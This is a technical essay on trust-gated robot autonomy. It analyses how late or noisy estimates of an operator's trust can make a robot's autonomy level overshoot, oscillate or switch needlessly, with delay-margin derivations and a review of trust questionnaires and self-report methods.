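# Delay and noise in real-time trust estimates, and how they destabilise robot autonomy that depends on trust

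## How a robot's autonomy comes to depend on an estimate of trust

Many robots and automated vehicles can work at more than one level of autonomy. A search robot may go only where its operator steers it, or it may take a destination and find its own way there. Usually the operator chooses the level, or the designers fix it in advance. In *trust-gated autonomy*, a program instead sets the level using a running estimate of how much the operator trusts the robot. Typically the robot gets more autonomy when the estimate is high and less when it is low.

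There are practical reasons to match a robot's autonomy to its operator's trust. People who distrust a capable machine tend to micromanage it or leave it unused, and people who trust a poor one too much fail to catch its mistakes. Matching autonomy to trust should at least keep the robot from startling its operator. But nobody can measure trust directly, so the program has to infer it from signs such as questionnaire answers, takeovers, eye movements or skin conductance. The robot changes its behaviour based on these data even though they arrive late, at intervals and with errors.

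Trust here means the operator's attitude that the robot will do its task well enough to be relied on. This is close to Lee and See's definition, which *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes as dominant in the literature. Reliance is behaviour, such as leaving the robot in charge or looking away from it. Trust and reliance are usually correlated, but only loosely. An operator with three other tasks may leave a distrusted robot running because there is no time to drive it, and one who trusts the robot may take over just to get a better look at something. The same article recounts an experiment by Schmitt and colleagues in which people answered comprehension questions with help from a chatbot. Participants' stated trust differed so much from their behaviour that the experimenters coined the phrase "trust reliance paradox".

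### One cycle of the loop

For example, a robot might be searching a damaged building at high autonomy while its operator sits in a van outside. The robot picks its own route and gets stuck in a doorway. The operator sees this on the video feed, and their trust falls over the next minute or so. They send a correction, or give a lower rating when prompted on screen, and a sensor records it. An estimator, the program that turns raw measurements into a number, a probability or a range, lowers its trust estimate. The autonomy rule, the function or threshold that turns the estimate into a level of autonomy, then gives the robot less freedom. The robot now follows the operator's steering through the doorway, and the operator judges it on that behaviour.

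This is feedback, which means the result of a process becomes one of its inputs. A household thermostat works the same way, since the heater warms the room and the warmth eventually switches the heater off. Engineers call the strength of the returning effect the loop gain.

The loop's behaviour also depends on how autonomy affects trust. If more autonomy leads to more visible mistakes, trust falls after autonomy rises, and autonomy then comes down again. This loop opposes every change, as a thermostat does, and it is the kind in which delay can cause swings. If more autonomy improves the robot's performance, the loop reinforces changes instead. *Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust* (2024) reports an experiment in which people guiding a robot along a path tracked it more accurately at the higher autonomy level and also trusted the robot more, although they had less control.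 In that setting, a trust-gated rule would tend to raise autonomy to its maximum or, after a bad start, lower it to its minimum, and leave it there.

In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) describe a closed loop with five parts: the operator's judgement of performance, the operator's trust and interventions, the robot's controller, and an interface in each direction. They fitted the trust part to data from 51 people who supervised a simulated group of robots searching for survivors. In their model, the next value of trust depends on the current value and on how well the robots have recently performed. Letting trust depend on an earlier value as well made little difference for any participant. The robots did not respond to the trust estimate, which Williams and colleagues leave to future work. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted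 Delivery* (2025) does not have the robot respond to a trust estimate either. It finds that people are more likely to send a delivery robot out on its own when their trust is high, and gives an experiment with live trust estimates as the next step.

Autonomy rules come in two broad kinds. Under a graded rule, a small change in the trust estimate produces a small change in autonomy. Under a threshold rule, errors in the estimate have no effect while it is far from the threshold, but near the threshold a tiny error can cause a complete handover. A very steep graded rule behaves much like a threshold. Rules commonly give the robot more autonomy as trust rises, but *Trust-based Multi-Robot Symbolic Motion Planning with a Human-in-the-Loop* (2018) does the opposite. It uses real-time trust analysis to switch between two modes of route planning. When trust is low, the robot plans its own cautious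 path from the centre of one map cell to the next. When trust is high and the operator is not overloaded, the operator draws a shorter path between the obstacles and relies on the robot to follow it. A trust estimate can also be used to control something other than autonomy. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020) uses one, together with an estimate of workload, to vary how transparent the automation is to its user.

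### A Bayesian design from 2023

Li and Zhang (2023), in *Trust-Preserved Human-Robot Shared Autonomy enabled by Bayesian Relational Event Modeling*, closed the loop between estimated trust and robot autonomy in a simulated search-and-rescue game. One person and two robots look for victims in buildings after an earthquake. One building has a gas leak that may explode, and only the robots can sense the gas. The person can ask a robot what it is doing or order it to a building. If the order conflicts with the robot's current task, the robot either complies or replies that something else has to come first. Because the design is for operators who may be far from their robots, the estimator uses only the messages and their times, not cameras or skin sensors.

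Li and Zhang define a robot's autonomy level as 1 − α, where α is the probability that the robot follows an order that contradicts its own reasoning. A robot at level 0.9 follows one such order in ten, on average.

The estimator is a relational event model, a method for analysing who contacts whom in a group, and when. It assigns a rate to every possible message:

rate = λ₀ × exp(θ₁S₁ + θ₂S₂ + …)

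Here λ₀ is a base rate. Each S describes a circumstance, such as how often this sender has already sent this kind of message to this receiver, whether the sender is human, or how much the sender trusts the receiver. Each θ is the weight of that circumstance. Li and Zhang obtain each participant's weights from practice games. After these games, the participant also rates their trust in each robot on a ten-point scale. In the practice games, a person might, for example, send fewer status queries to a robot they trust.

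During the real task the weights stay fixed and the inference runs the other way, from messages to trust. After each observation interval the estimator applies Bayes' rule:

new probability of a trust value ∝ (likelihood of the latest messages, given that value) × (previous probability of that value)

Silence counts as evidence as well, because the likelihood includes the chance that nobody sent anything else in the gaps.

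The estimator outputs a probability distribution over trust values. Li and Zhang ordinarily take its mean as the trust level and, in settled periods, set the robot's autonomy level in proportion to it. If both run from 0 to 1 and match exactly, a robot with a mean trust of 0.7 follows three in ten conflicting orders. The mean ignores the distribution's spread, so a distribution concentrated around 0.5 and one split evenly between 0.2 and 0.8 produce the same behaviour, even though the second is much less certain. For safety-critical work, Li and Zhang suggest replacing the mean with a risk-averse measure. They also worry that only matching autonomy to trust would leave a new or recently distrusted robot underused, so at those times the robot adds trust repair, for instance by explaining why it is going against an order.

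Sixteen students played the game with these adaptive robots and with robots whose autonomy stayed fixed at a level based on the trust each student had reported after practice. With the adaptive robots, significantly more games ended without an explosion (nearly all of them did), and the students sent fewer commands. Successful games took about as long either way. All 16 students preferred the adaptive version, though two also wanted a manual override. The adaptive robots also repaired trust, and Li and Zhang attribute much of the benefit to that, so it is hard to say how much came from adjusting autonomy. The outcomes they report (success, duration, number of commands, ratings) don't show how steady the autonomy level was during a game.

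### Where lateness and error enter

The *sampling interval* is the time between successive measurements, during which the system acts on the last one. Li and Zhang's estimator treats trust as constant within each interval. If the operator loses trust just after an interval begins, the robot keeps acting on the old estimate until the interval ends. Williams and colleagues capped the interval by pausing their simulation whenever 45 seconds had passed without a trust report.

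*Measurement delay* is the time between a change in trust and the first moment the sensor's output can reflect it. For example, if the sensor relies on the operator's messages, an operator who has lost trust in a robot may have no reason to send it one until it next does something odd. A more sensitive sensor would not detect the change any sooner.

*Smoothing lag* comes from averaging. A seven-day mean temperature stays high two days into a cold spell because five of its days were warm. The previous distribution in Bayes' rule has a comparable effect, because the old evidence in it continues to influence the new estimate.

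*Measurement noise* is variation in the measurement that does not come from variation in trust. For example, skin conductance, one candidate signal of trust, also responds to heat. Akash, Hu and colleagues (2018) therefore kept their laboratory at 72–74°F (about 22–23°C) while recording it for *A Classification Model for Sensing Human Trust in Machines*. In the rescue game, a status query sent out of curiosity would be noise.

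Delay can also come from the operator. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, put 40 people in a driving simulator and asked them eight times per drive how much they trusted the car at that moment. In one drive the car twice swerved hard into the next lane for about 20 seconds. Among drivers who met this failure early, trust fell straight after the first swerve. It had begun to recover ten seconds after the second swerve ended, and it kept rising over later ratings. These drivers also watched the road more closely, but stopped doing so about as quickly as they had started. An estimator based on their glances might have judged that trust was back to normal while it was still rising.

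Suppose a driver's trust has a time constant of 60 seconds, meaning that it takes 60 seconds to move about 63% of the way to its new level. Even a perfect, instantaneous sensor would show this gradual change, because the trust itself changes slowly. Only delay, sampling and smoothing make the estimate lag behind the driver's current trust. This lag can destabilise the loop, whereas slow changes in trust can steady it. When trust changes slowly, a measurement that is ten seconds old is still close to the current value, so the same sensor delay causes less error.

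A single time constant is a simplification. Williams and colleagues placed about a third of their participants in a group whose trust fell faster than it rose. *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (2021) cites an experiment by Desai and colleagues in which operators showed a similar pattern in their behaviour, waiting longer to return to autonomy than to leave it.

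### Overshoot, oscillation and needless switching

Several different faults can look much the same in a log of autonomy levels. One is *overshoot*, in which the level moves past its final value before settling. Suppose a drop in trust should lower autonomy from 0.8 to 0.5. If the trust estimate is late, the rule may keep lowering autonomy after trust has begun to recover, so the level falls to 0.3 before returning to 0.5.

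In a *sustained oscillation*, the feedback loop keeps the autonomy level rising and falling without any outside disturbance. Scallen, Hancock and Duley (1995), in *Pilot performance and preference for short cycles of automation*, described how this could happen in a cockpit where automation responds to workload rather than trust. An overloaded pilot triggers the automation, conditions stabilise within moments, and the system returns manual control. The effort of taking over is then enough to trigger the automation again.

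*Noise-driven switching* comes from errors in the estimate and would occur even if autonomy had no effect on trust. O'Hara and Higgins (2020), in *Adaptive Automation*, a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, give the example of a performance measure that drifts back and forth across its threshold every few seconds and changes the automation each time. They expect physiological measures to be worse because these can rise and fall quickly.

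One way to distinguish an oscillation sustained by the feedback loop from the effect of noise is to hold the robot's autonomy fixed and keep recording the trust estimate. The oscillation will die away, whereas noise will keep moving the estimate across the threshold.

All of these mean extra changes of control for the operator, and each change adds a burden. Scallen and colleagues had six pilots do a tracking task that alternated between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. Unexpectedly, the pilots tracked best on the 15-second cycle, but they also tended to report more mental effort and time pressure on it. They found the changes moderately distracting. With only six pilots and switches on a fixed timetable, the experiment provides little evidence about handovers at unpredictable moments.

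In *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019), twelve people drove a real robot through a building, and both the operator and a program could switch it between manual and autonomous driving. There were about 15 switches per run, compared with 9 when only the operator could switch. The program made fewer than 4 of the 15, so the operators were also switching more often. Some operators steered closer to a hazard sign to read it, and the program registered the detour as poor performance and switched. The program was responding to navigation performance, but a trust estimator that mistook the same detour for a sign of trust or distrust could start a similar conflict over control.

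One risk of handing control back to a driver is distraction. In *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving*, Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2022) studied 30 people on public roads and found that they responded to a take-over request by looking away from the road, towards the instrument cluster. A car that hands back control every minute or two because its trust estimate is late or noisy risks causing that glance each time, just as the driver becomes responsible for driving.

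## When delay can make the loop oscillate

A late trust estimate can make a trust-gated robot oscillate only if the loop opposes changes (negative feedback). If the loop reinforces changes (positive feedback), autonomy tends to run to an extreme whether or not the estimate is late.

### The sign of the loop

Under the usual kind of rule, the sign of the feedback depends on how autonomy affects trust, which depends largely on whether the robot succeeds. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) cites experiments from 1992 to 2017 in which people's trust rose after automation succeeded and fell after it failed. The same search robot could easily have negative feedback in rubble, where it gets stuck more often when it picks its own route, and positive feedback in an open corridor, where it drives better than its operator.

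What the robot does at low autonomy also affects whether the feedback is negative or positive. *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (2024) fits a model of trust to participants' ratings after each trial with a mobile robot arm that collected objects. In the fitted model, successful collections raise trust, failures lower it, and the robot can repair it by asking for help. If such a robot asked for help more often when trust was low, asking would raise trust and the robot would then ask less. This would be negative feedback even if its success rate never changed. But in the model, trust also falls when the person interrupts the robot. A low-autonomy mode that led people to interrupt more could therefore lower trust further, which would be positive feedback.

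*Human-Machine Bidirectional Trust-Aware Analysis and Design for Human-Led Truck Platooning* (Li, Yu and Lu, 2026) simulates positive feedback between a truck driver and a driverless truck following behind. The follower scores the driver's reliability and keeps a shorter gap when the score is high. If it follows smoothly, the driver comes to trust it, checks on it less and drives more naturally, which raises the score again until the pair settle into a stable state of high trust. If the follower behaves unpredictably, the driver becomes defensive and erratic, the follower turns more cautious, and the driver trusts it even less.

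Li and colleagues call this decline a negative loop, but in control terms it too is positive feedback, because each drop in trust leads to another. Their follower responds to its own score of the driver, not to an estimate of the driver's trust. Still, a trust-gated robot that works better with more freedom could get stuck at low autonomy in much the same way. A faster sensor would not help, because the low estimate would be correct.

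Reversing the autonomy rule, so that the robot gets more autonomy when trust is low, also reverses the sign of the loop.

### A model with one delay

Now suppose a robot makes more visible mistakes when it has more autonomy, so that the feedback is negative. The numbers here are illustrative and not fitted to data. Trust and autonomy both run from 0 to 1, and trust has a time constant τ of 60 seconds. Trust eventually settles 0.3 lower with full autonomy than with no autonomy. The autonomy rule has a slope of 10, so a rise of 0.01 in the trust estimate raises autonomy by 0.1.

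The loop gain K is the product of the two effects, 10 × 0.3 = 3. If the estimate rises by 0.01 and stays there, autonomy rises by 0.1, and trust eventually falls by 0.03.

There is one level of trust at which this loop can rest. The rule turns it into a level of autonomy, and that autonomy keeps trust where it is. Let x be the difference between the operator's trust and this equilibrium, and suppose that the estimate is accurate but L seconds old. Then

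τx′(t) = −x(t) − Kx(t − L)

Here x′(t) is the rate of change of x. The term −x(t) represents the tendency of trust to settle by itself, and the last term represents the effect of autonomy, which depends on trust L seconds ago.

With no delay, the feedback helps trust return to equilibrium faster after a disturbance, with a time constant of 60/(1 + 3) = 15 seconds instead of 60. With a delay, the robot still acts on old, low values after trust has recovered. It keeps its autonomy down and makes few mistakes, so trust rises past equilibrium. The delay then causes an overshoot in the other direction.

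Whether these swings die away depends on L. At the boundary between swings that shrink and swings that grow, their size stays constant, so trust can follow a cosine wave, x(t) = cos(ωt), where ω is 2π divided by the period. Putting this into the equation and expanding the delayed cosine gives

−τω sin(ωt) = −[1 + K cos(ωL)] cos(ωt) − K sin(ωL) sin(ωt)

For this to hold at every moment, the cosine terms must cancel and the sine terms must match:

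K cos(ωL) = −1 and K sin(ωL) = τω

Squaring both and adding them gives K² = 1 + τ²ω², so ω = √(K² − 1)/τ. The condition on the cosine then gives the delay margin, the largest delay at which the swings still die away for any smaller value:

L* = τ × arccos(−1/K) / √(K² − 1), for K > 1, with the angle in radians

This derivation finds a delay at which steady swings are possible, but doesn't prove that all shorter delays are safe and all longer ones unsafe. *Stability region and critical delay* (Nishiguchi, 2021) gives that result for a general equation of this type, and its formula reduces to the one derived here.

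With τ = 60 seconds and K = 3, the delay margin is 40.5 seconds, and the swings at that delay have a period of about 133 seconds. At this period, trust lags changes in autonomy by about 26 seconds because of its own time constant, and the delay in the estimate adds another 40.5 seconds. The total lag is half a period, so a correction that should oppose the swing reinforces it. Trust also completes only a third of its full response to each change in autonomy, and the loop gain of 3 exactly offsets this reduction.

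In this model, overshoot starts at a delay of about 6.6 seconds, well below the margin. With a delay of 20 seconds, trust swings around equilibrium with a period of 83 seconds, but each swing is less than a fifth as large as the one a period earlier. An operator would probably notice little beyond one overcorrection. With a delay of 30 seconds, each swing is more than half as large as the one a period earlier. Beyond 40.5 seconds the swings grow, but they level off as a sustained oscillation because autonomy cannot go above 1 or below 0.

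A steeper rule leaves less room for delay:

| Slope of the autonomy rule | Loop gain K | Delay margin | Period at the margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.9 | No limit | – |
| 5 | 1.5 | 123 s | 337 s |
| 10 | 3 | 40.5 s | 133 s |
| 20 | 6 | 17.6 s | 64 s |
| 40 | 12 | 8.3 s | 32 s |

At high gain the margin is close to πτ/(2K), so doubling the slope roughly halves it.

### Low gain, and trust that accumulates

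If K is 1 or less, no delay can destabilise this model. A swing comes back no larger after each trip around the loop, and the slowness of trust shrinks it further. For the example robot, K stays within this limit if the slope is no more than about 3.3. A designer could achieve that by spreading the full range of autonomy over at least 0.3 on the trust scale.

Nishiguchi's theorem has a counterpart for positive feedback. If a lasting rise in the estimate eventually leads to an equal or larger rise in trust, the loop does not return to equilibrium at any delay. If it leads to a smaller rise, the loop settles at any delay. Positive feedback therefore runs to an extreme only if it is strong enough, whatever the delay.

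The safety of low gain rests entirely on the term −x(t). It stands for an assumption about people, that for any fixed level of performance there is a level of trust at which they settle. Trust could instead accumulate. Each success would add a little and each failure would remove a little, and a steady run of good or bad performance would keep moving trust until it reached the end of the scale. In that case the model becomes

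x′(t) = −kx(t − L)

where k is the rate at which a given excess in the estimate, through extra autonomy, wears trust down. Trying a cosine wave again gives cos(ωL) = 0 and ω = k, so

L* = π/(2k)

If the settling term is removed from the example and nothing else changes, so that k = K/τ, every gain has a delay limit. At a loop gain of 3, the delay margin falls only from 40.5 to 31.4 seconds. At a gain of 0.9, the loop was stable at any delay with the settling term, but without it the margin is 105 seconds. A questionnaire score that reached the robot two minutes late would therefore destabilise the rule that had seemed safe.

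So if a designer is relying on low gain, it matters a good deal whether trust settles or accumulates. It matters much less when the rule is steep, because the effect of autonomy is then much stronger than trust's tendency to settle.

### Threshold rules

A hard threshold is like a graded rule with an infinitely steep slope, and its delay margin is zero.

Suppose the robot uses high autonomy when the trust estimate is above 0.6 and low autonomy when it is below. Trust would settle at 0.45 under high autonomy and 0.75 under low autonomy, each 0.15 from the threshold. The time constant is still 60 seconds, and the estimate is 20 seconds late.

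Under high autonomy, trust falls below the 0.6 threshold. The robot doesn't respond for another 20 seconds, and by then trust has reached 0.56. The robot switches to low autonomy and trust starts to rise. Trust takes 15 seconds to get back to 0.6 and rises for 20 more, to 0.64, before the robot switches back. The operator gets a full handover every 35 seconds, and autonomy goes through a complete cycle every 70 seconds, while trust moves only about 0.04 either side of the threshold. A swing that small would be hard to see on most rating scales.

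With settling levels a distance d either side of the threshold, the general expressions are

swing in trust = ± d(1 − e^(−L/τ))

period = 2[L + τ ln(2 − e^(−L/τ))]

When the delay is short compared with the time constant, the period is about four times the delay, so shortening the delay makes handovers more frequent under a threshold rule. If the designers replace the sensor with one that is only 5 seconds late, trust moves by just 0.012 either way, but the cycle shortens to 19 seconds and the operator has a handover about every 10 seconds. With a graded rule, cutting the delay enough would have stopped the oscillation.

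The cycle occurs only if each mode pushes trust back across the threshold. *Period adding and incrementing bifurcations* (2014) gives the same condition for an on–off controller, that the system must move towards the target from both sides. If trust in the search robot settled at 0.65 even under high autonomy, the robot would stay in that mode. When the condition holds, a controller with no delay would in theory switch infinitely fast and hold trust exactly at the threshold. *Twenty Hopf-like bifurcations in piecewise-smooth dynamical systems* (2019) describes how a delay turns this into a repeating cycle, which is larger the further the controller is from switching instantly.

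The two phases of the example cycle are equally long because the settling levels are symmetrical and trust rises as fast as it falls. Many people lose trust faster than they regain it, so the low-autonomy phase of a real cycle would probably be longer.

### How fast people's trust moves

How realistic the 60-second example is depends on how quickly real operators' trust changes. Williams and colleagues' experiment with simulated search robots can be used to estimate this in seconds, though the estimate requires some care.

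The participants watched a ring of robots search a 50-kilometre square for 30 survivors. They could widen the ring to search faster, or narrow it to detect survivors more reliably. Between decisions they did subtractions for points. A questionnaire before each session set their starting level of trust. During the session they reported each rise or fall in their trust, and each report moved their recorded trust by 5 percentage points. After a one-minute practice, each person did two full sessions. Williams and colleagues fitted their models to the first session and tested the predictions on the second.

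The basic model is

next trust = A × current trust + B × recent performance + G

Recent performance is the rate of finding survivors over a recent time window, compared with a benchmark based on the average since the start. A, B and G have one set of values when performance is below the benchmark and another when it is at or above it. Four more modes apply near the ends of the scale and keep trust between 0 and 100%. Engineers call this a switched linear model because it switches between modes and its equation is linear within each one.

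A is the model's pole, the fraction of a deviation in trust that remains one step later. A pole near 1 means that trust changes slowly. When Williams and colleagues let the next value of trust depend on two past values, each participant's model had one dominant pole between 0.9 and 1.0 and another smaller than 0.1. The effect of the smaller pole vanished almost at once, which is why the second past value added so little.

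The time constant for a pole A is the length of a step divided by −ln A. A pole of 0.9 gives about 9.5 steps, and a pole of 0.99 gives about 100. Williams and colleagues do not state how long a step is. They count the window in steps in their formula for recent performance and report the same window lengths in seconds, which suggests one step per second. If the steps were half a second long, all the times below would halve.

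They also grouped participants by the poles of their individual models and found three clusters:

| Cluster | Share of participants | Time constant, poor performance | Time constant, good performance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ambivalent | 59% | 500 s (pole 0.998) | 330 s (pole 0.997) |
| Pessimistic | 33% | 83 s (pole 0.988) | 330 s (pole 0.997) |
| Optimistic | 8% | 250 s (pole 0.996) | 34 s (pole 0.971) |

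These times assume one-second steps. If they are accurate, the 60-second example is towards the fast end. Some individuals were faster, since a pole of 0.9 means a time constant under 10 seconds.

These figures are not entirely reliable. When the pole is close to 1, a small difference in it makes a large difference to the time constant, so a pole rounded to 0.998 could mean anything from 400 to 670 seconds. The reporting method may also have made trust look slower than it was. People reported changes only occasionally, and if the recorded value stayed constant between reports, most steps contained no change, which pulls the fitted pole towards 1. In the pessimistic cluster, the fitted weight B was negative, so better performance within each mode lowers predicted trust. This odd result suggests that the poles in this cluster partly compensate for something the model leaves out.

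For all participants together, both main poles came out as 1.00, the highest value that the fitting procedure allowed. Either accumulating trust or very slow settling would give this result, and the data can't distinguish them at two decimal places. A designer therefore cannot use this experiment as evidence that a gain below 1 is safe at any delay.

The window for recent performance tells something else about speed. The best-fitting window was 30 seconds for the population model, 90 seconds for the ambivalent and optimistic clusters and 120 seconds for the pessimistic one. Williams and colleagues tried nothing longer than 120 seconds, so for the pessimistic cluster the true best value may be higher. If operators really judge robots on their average performance over such a window, this adds lateness inside the person, on top of any delay in the sensor. In the running example, a 30-second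 window would lower the delay margin from 40.5 to about 30 seconds, and a 120-second window would lower it to about 20. (A filter in the estimator uses up the margin in a similar way.)

A single event can change trust a lot. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), people's mean trust in a robot that delivered construction materials was 76.5 after it succeeded and 57.0 after it then failed. An apology with a sad face raised it to 65.6. In *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction*, Liu, Akash and colleagues (2021) had people watch a simulated automated car drive through ten intersections and rate their trust after each one. In some drives the car occasionally braked late and hard. One such stop sharply reduced trust, which recovered over the next few smooth stops more slowly than it had first built up. A group they called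 "skeptical" started with less trust and lost it faster than a "confident" group.

People rated their trust only after each event, so neither experiment shows whether it fell in one second or thirty. But if trust drops almost at once when the robot fails, a single time constant of several minutes poorly describes trust just after a failure, when a trust-gated robot most needs to respond.

### Whether trust is too slow for delay to matter

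If trust changes over minutes and a sensor responds within seconds, the estimate would never be very wrong, and delay would matter little in practice. Dekarske, Bales and colleagues (2024) note in *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* that many studies do treat trust as a slowly changing value and measure it after a trial or at regular intervals.

For a gentle graded rule, the objection is mostly right. The delay margin grows in proportion to the time constant, so if trust had a time constant of 300 seconds, the example robot would tolerate a delay of more than three minutes with a slope of 10, but only about 41 seconds with a slope of 40. With the threshold rule, the robot would oscillate even if trust changed this slowly. If the estimate were 20 seconds late, the robot would change mode about every 39 seconds, while trust moved just 0.01 either way.

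## Self-reports and the interval between them

The simplest way for a robot to find out how much its operator trusts it is to ask. Self-report is also the most common way to measure trust in robots, according to *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, because it is cheap and easy to repeat. But *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* points out that most researchers have measured trust only once, at the end of an experiment. A robot that adjusts its autonomy during a task needs reports while the task is still under way.

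### Questionnaires before, after and during a task

The most widely used trust questionnaire has 12 items and dates from 2000. People rate statements such as "I am wary of the system" and "The system is dependable" from 1 to 7, and their score is the average after the ratings of negative statements are reversed. In *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) reviewed 30 ways of measuring trust and noted that researchers usually give this questionnaire only at the end of a task or a block of trials, because it is long.

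Trust questionnaires don't all measure the same thing. *Trust in Autonomous Human--Robot Collaboration* (2026) used two. One mainly collects judgements of performance, such as the percentage of the time that the robot was reliable. The other is more about the experience of working with the robot, such as whether its movements made the person uneasy. Someone could easily feel uneasy beside a robot arm that they would rely on to finish the job, so the first questionnaire seems the better fit for setting autonomy.

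The driving studies in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* used a multi-item questionnaire once before and once after each drive, which is frequent enough to follow trust from one drive to the next. Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, describe an experiment by Beggiato and colleagues in which 15 people used adaptive cruise control on ten drives over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive and was stable from the fifth. A car could use scores like these to choose its level of autonomy at the start of a drive, but the next score would come too late for it to respond to a failure halfway through.

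*Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* (Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues, 2013) points out that scores from the end of a run hide changes during the run and are open to primacy–recency bias, in which the first and last events weigh more than those in between. A robot that failed in its last minute could get a much lower score than one that failed in the middle.

Researchers use shorter questionnaires to get answers during a task. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, cut the 12-item questionnaire to three items, and the short version still detected differences in how trustworthy an AI system was. Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021), in *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, had 42 people rate six statements 21 times per session, after watching video clips of an automated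 car. The clips lasted 26 seconds on average. Ebinger and colleagues asked their drivers one question over the intercom, and the drivers answered aloud with a number from 1 to 7.

Researchers disagree about measuring trust with a single question. Walker and colleagues would do so only when there is no alternative. Kohn and colleagues accept single questions more readily, because one item from a longer questionnaire often predicts outcomes about as well as the whole. But they found that researchers very often write their own question instead of taking one from a tested questionnaire, which makes results hard to compare.

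Reports of a rise or fall in trust, which Williams and colleagues used in their 2025 experiment, are quicker still. Some versions also let operators report no change. Each report takes only a button press, and operators can make dozens in a session.

### Errors in the answers

Answers come in steps, whatever the format. In the running example, the autonomy rule has a slope of 10, so it goes from no autonomy to full autonomy over a tenth of the trust scale. One point on a seven-point scale is a sixth of the trust scale, so if the robot relies on a single seven-point question, a one-point change can switch it between no autonomy and full autonomy, and the graded rule behaves like a threshold.

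| Form of answer | Smallest step on a 0-to-1 trust scale | Change in autonomy at slope 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One seven-point item | 0.167 | Full range |
| Mean of three seven-point items | 0.056 | 0.56 |
| Up/down button worth 5 percentage points | 0.050 | 0.50 |
| Mean of six seven-point items | 0.028 | 0.28 |
| Mean of 12 seven-point items | 0.014 | 0.14 |
| Slider from 0 to 100 | 0.010 | 0.10 |

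A slider has the finest steps, but some of the extra detail is noise because people can't necessarily tell a trust of 63 from a trust of 64.

Up/down reports have a different problem because their errors accumulate. If each press is worth 5 points, an operator would have to press four times to record the 20-point fall that followed the delivery robot's failure in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*. If they pressed once and went back to work, the recorded value would be 15 points too high, and that error would carry into later values because each press only adds to or subtracts from the previous one.

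The last answer can also influence the next one if the operator can see it. People who start from a given number often adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. Dekarske and colleagues gave people a trust slider that stayed where they left it. Resetting it would have removed the old answer, but it might also have prompted people to give a new rating at that moment. The researchers did not measure whether anchoring occurred. If it did, the slider would have moved less than trust did, and a robot using it would have been slow to detect large changes in trust.

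People also use scales differently. In McGrath and colleagues' first study, people who had read the same description of an AI system gave trust scores with a standard deviation of 0.8 to 1.2 points on the seven-point scale. Some of them presumably trusted the system more than others, but this spread is 13 to 20% of the scale, and the example rule goes from its lowest to its highest autonomy within 10% of the scale. Some differences have nothing to do with the robot. Walker and colleagues warn that people in some cultures may tend to give positive answers, and Kohn and colleagues report that the 12-item questionnaire is biased towards positive scores.

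A feedback loop can offset most of a constant bias in an operator's answers by lowering the operator's actual trust. Suppose the answers are always 0.1 too high. Without feedback, this would raise autonomy by its full range. But in the running example, more autonomy lowers the operator's trust and therefore their answers, so the loop settles with autonomy only 0.25 higher than it should be and trust 0.075 lower.

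Repeated use can add a growing bias. One of the 12 statements is "I am familiar with the system", and agreement with it could rise over a long shift even if the robot's performance did not change.

In a 1996 questionnaire, people rated their trust and then rated how confident they were in that rating. An estimator could use the confidence rating to decide how much weight to give the trust rating, but Kohn and colleagues found that many later researchers left the confidence question out.

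### The effect of being asked

Psychologists have found that answering questions about a behaviour can change the behaviour, so a trust questionnaire might affect the trust it measures. This is hard to test directly, because a comparison group that did not answer the questionnaire would have no trust scores.

Schrills, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning trust in AI research*, looked instead for an effect on behaviour. They had 149 people judge patterns in pictures with the help of an AI system's recommendations. Each person filled in a long or a short trust questionnaire before either the first or the second block of pictures. Neither the length nor the timing made a detectable difference to how often people agreed with the AI system or how long they took. Trust scores were only weakly related to agreement.

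This is fairly reassuring about a single questionnaire between two blocks of work. But a prompt every 30 seconds is much more intrusive. Schrills and colleagues' participants also had no reason to think their answers would change what the system did.

Better evidence that answering takes attention away from the task comes from ratings of workload, not trust. In *An experimental evaluation of instantaneous self-assessment as a measure of workload* (1996), people rated their workload at intervals while doing a tracking task. These ratings agreed reasonably well with ratings from the end of the task and with heart rate variability. But people tracked less accurately during the periods when they had to give ratings, whether they answered by hand or aloud, so a spoken question like Ebinger and colleagues' probably interferes with the task too.

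Ayoub and colleagues avoided this conflict because their participants answered between clips, when there was no car to watch. The operator of a real vehicle would often have to answer while it was moving.

### How long the robot can hold an answer

Suppose the operator in the running example answers a question every h seconds. To isolate the effect of the interval, assume the answers are exact and take effect at once. The robot keeps using each answer until the next one arrives, which engineers call a zero-order hold.

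As before, x is the difference between the operator's trust and its equilibrium. When an answer shows a difference of x₀, the rule sets autonomy accordingly and keeps it there. At this fixed level of autonomy, trust would eventually settle at −Kx₀. During the interval it covers a fraction 1 − a of the way there, where

a = e^(−h/τ)

At the next answer, the difference is therefore

x₁ = ax₀ − K(1 − a)x₀ = [a − K(1 − a)]x₀

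The term ax₀ is what would remain of the original difference without feedback, and the other term is the effect of the held correction. Each further interval multiplies the difference by the same number, a − K(1 − a). If this number is positive, trust returns to equilibrium without overshooting. If it is between 0 and −1, trust crosses equilibrium in each interval but ends closer to it. If it is below −1, each swing is larger than the last.

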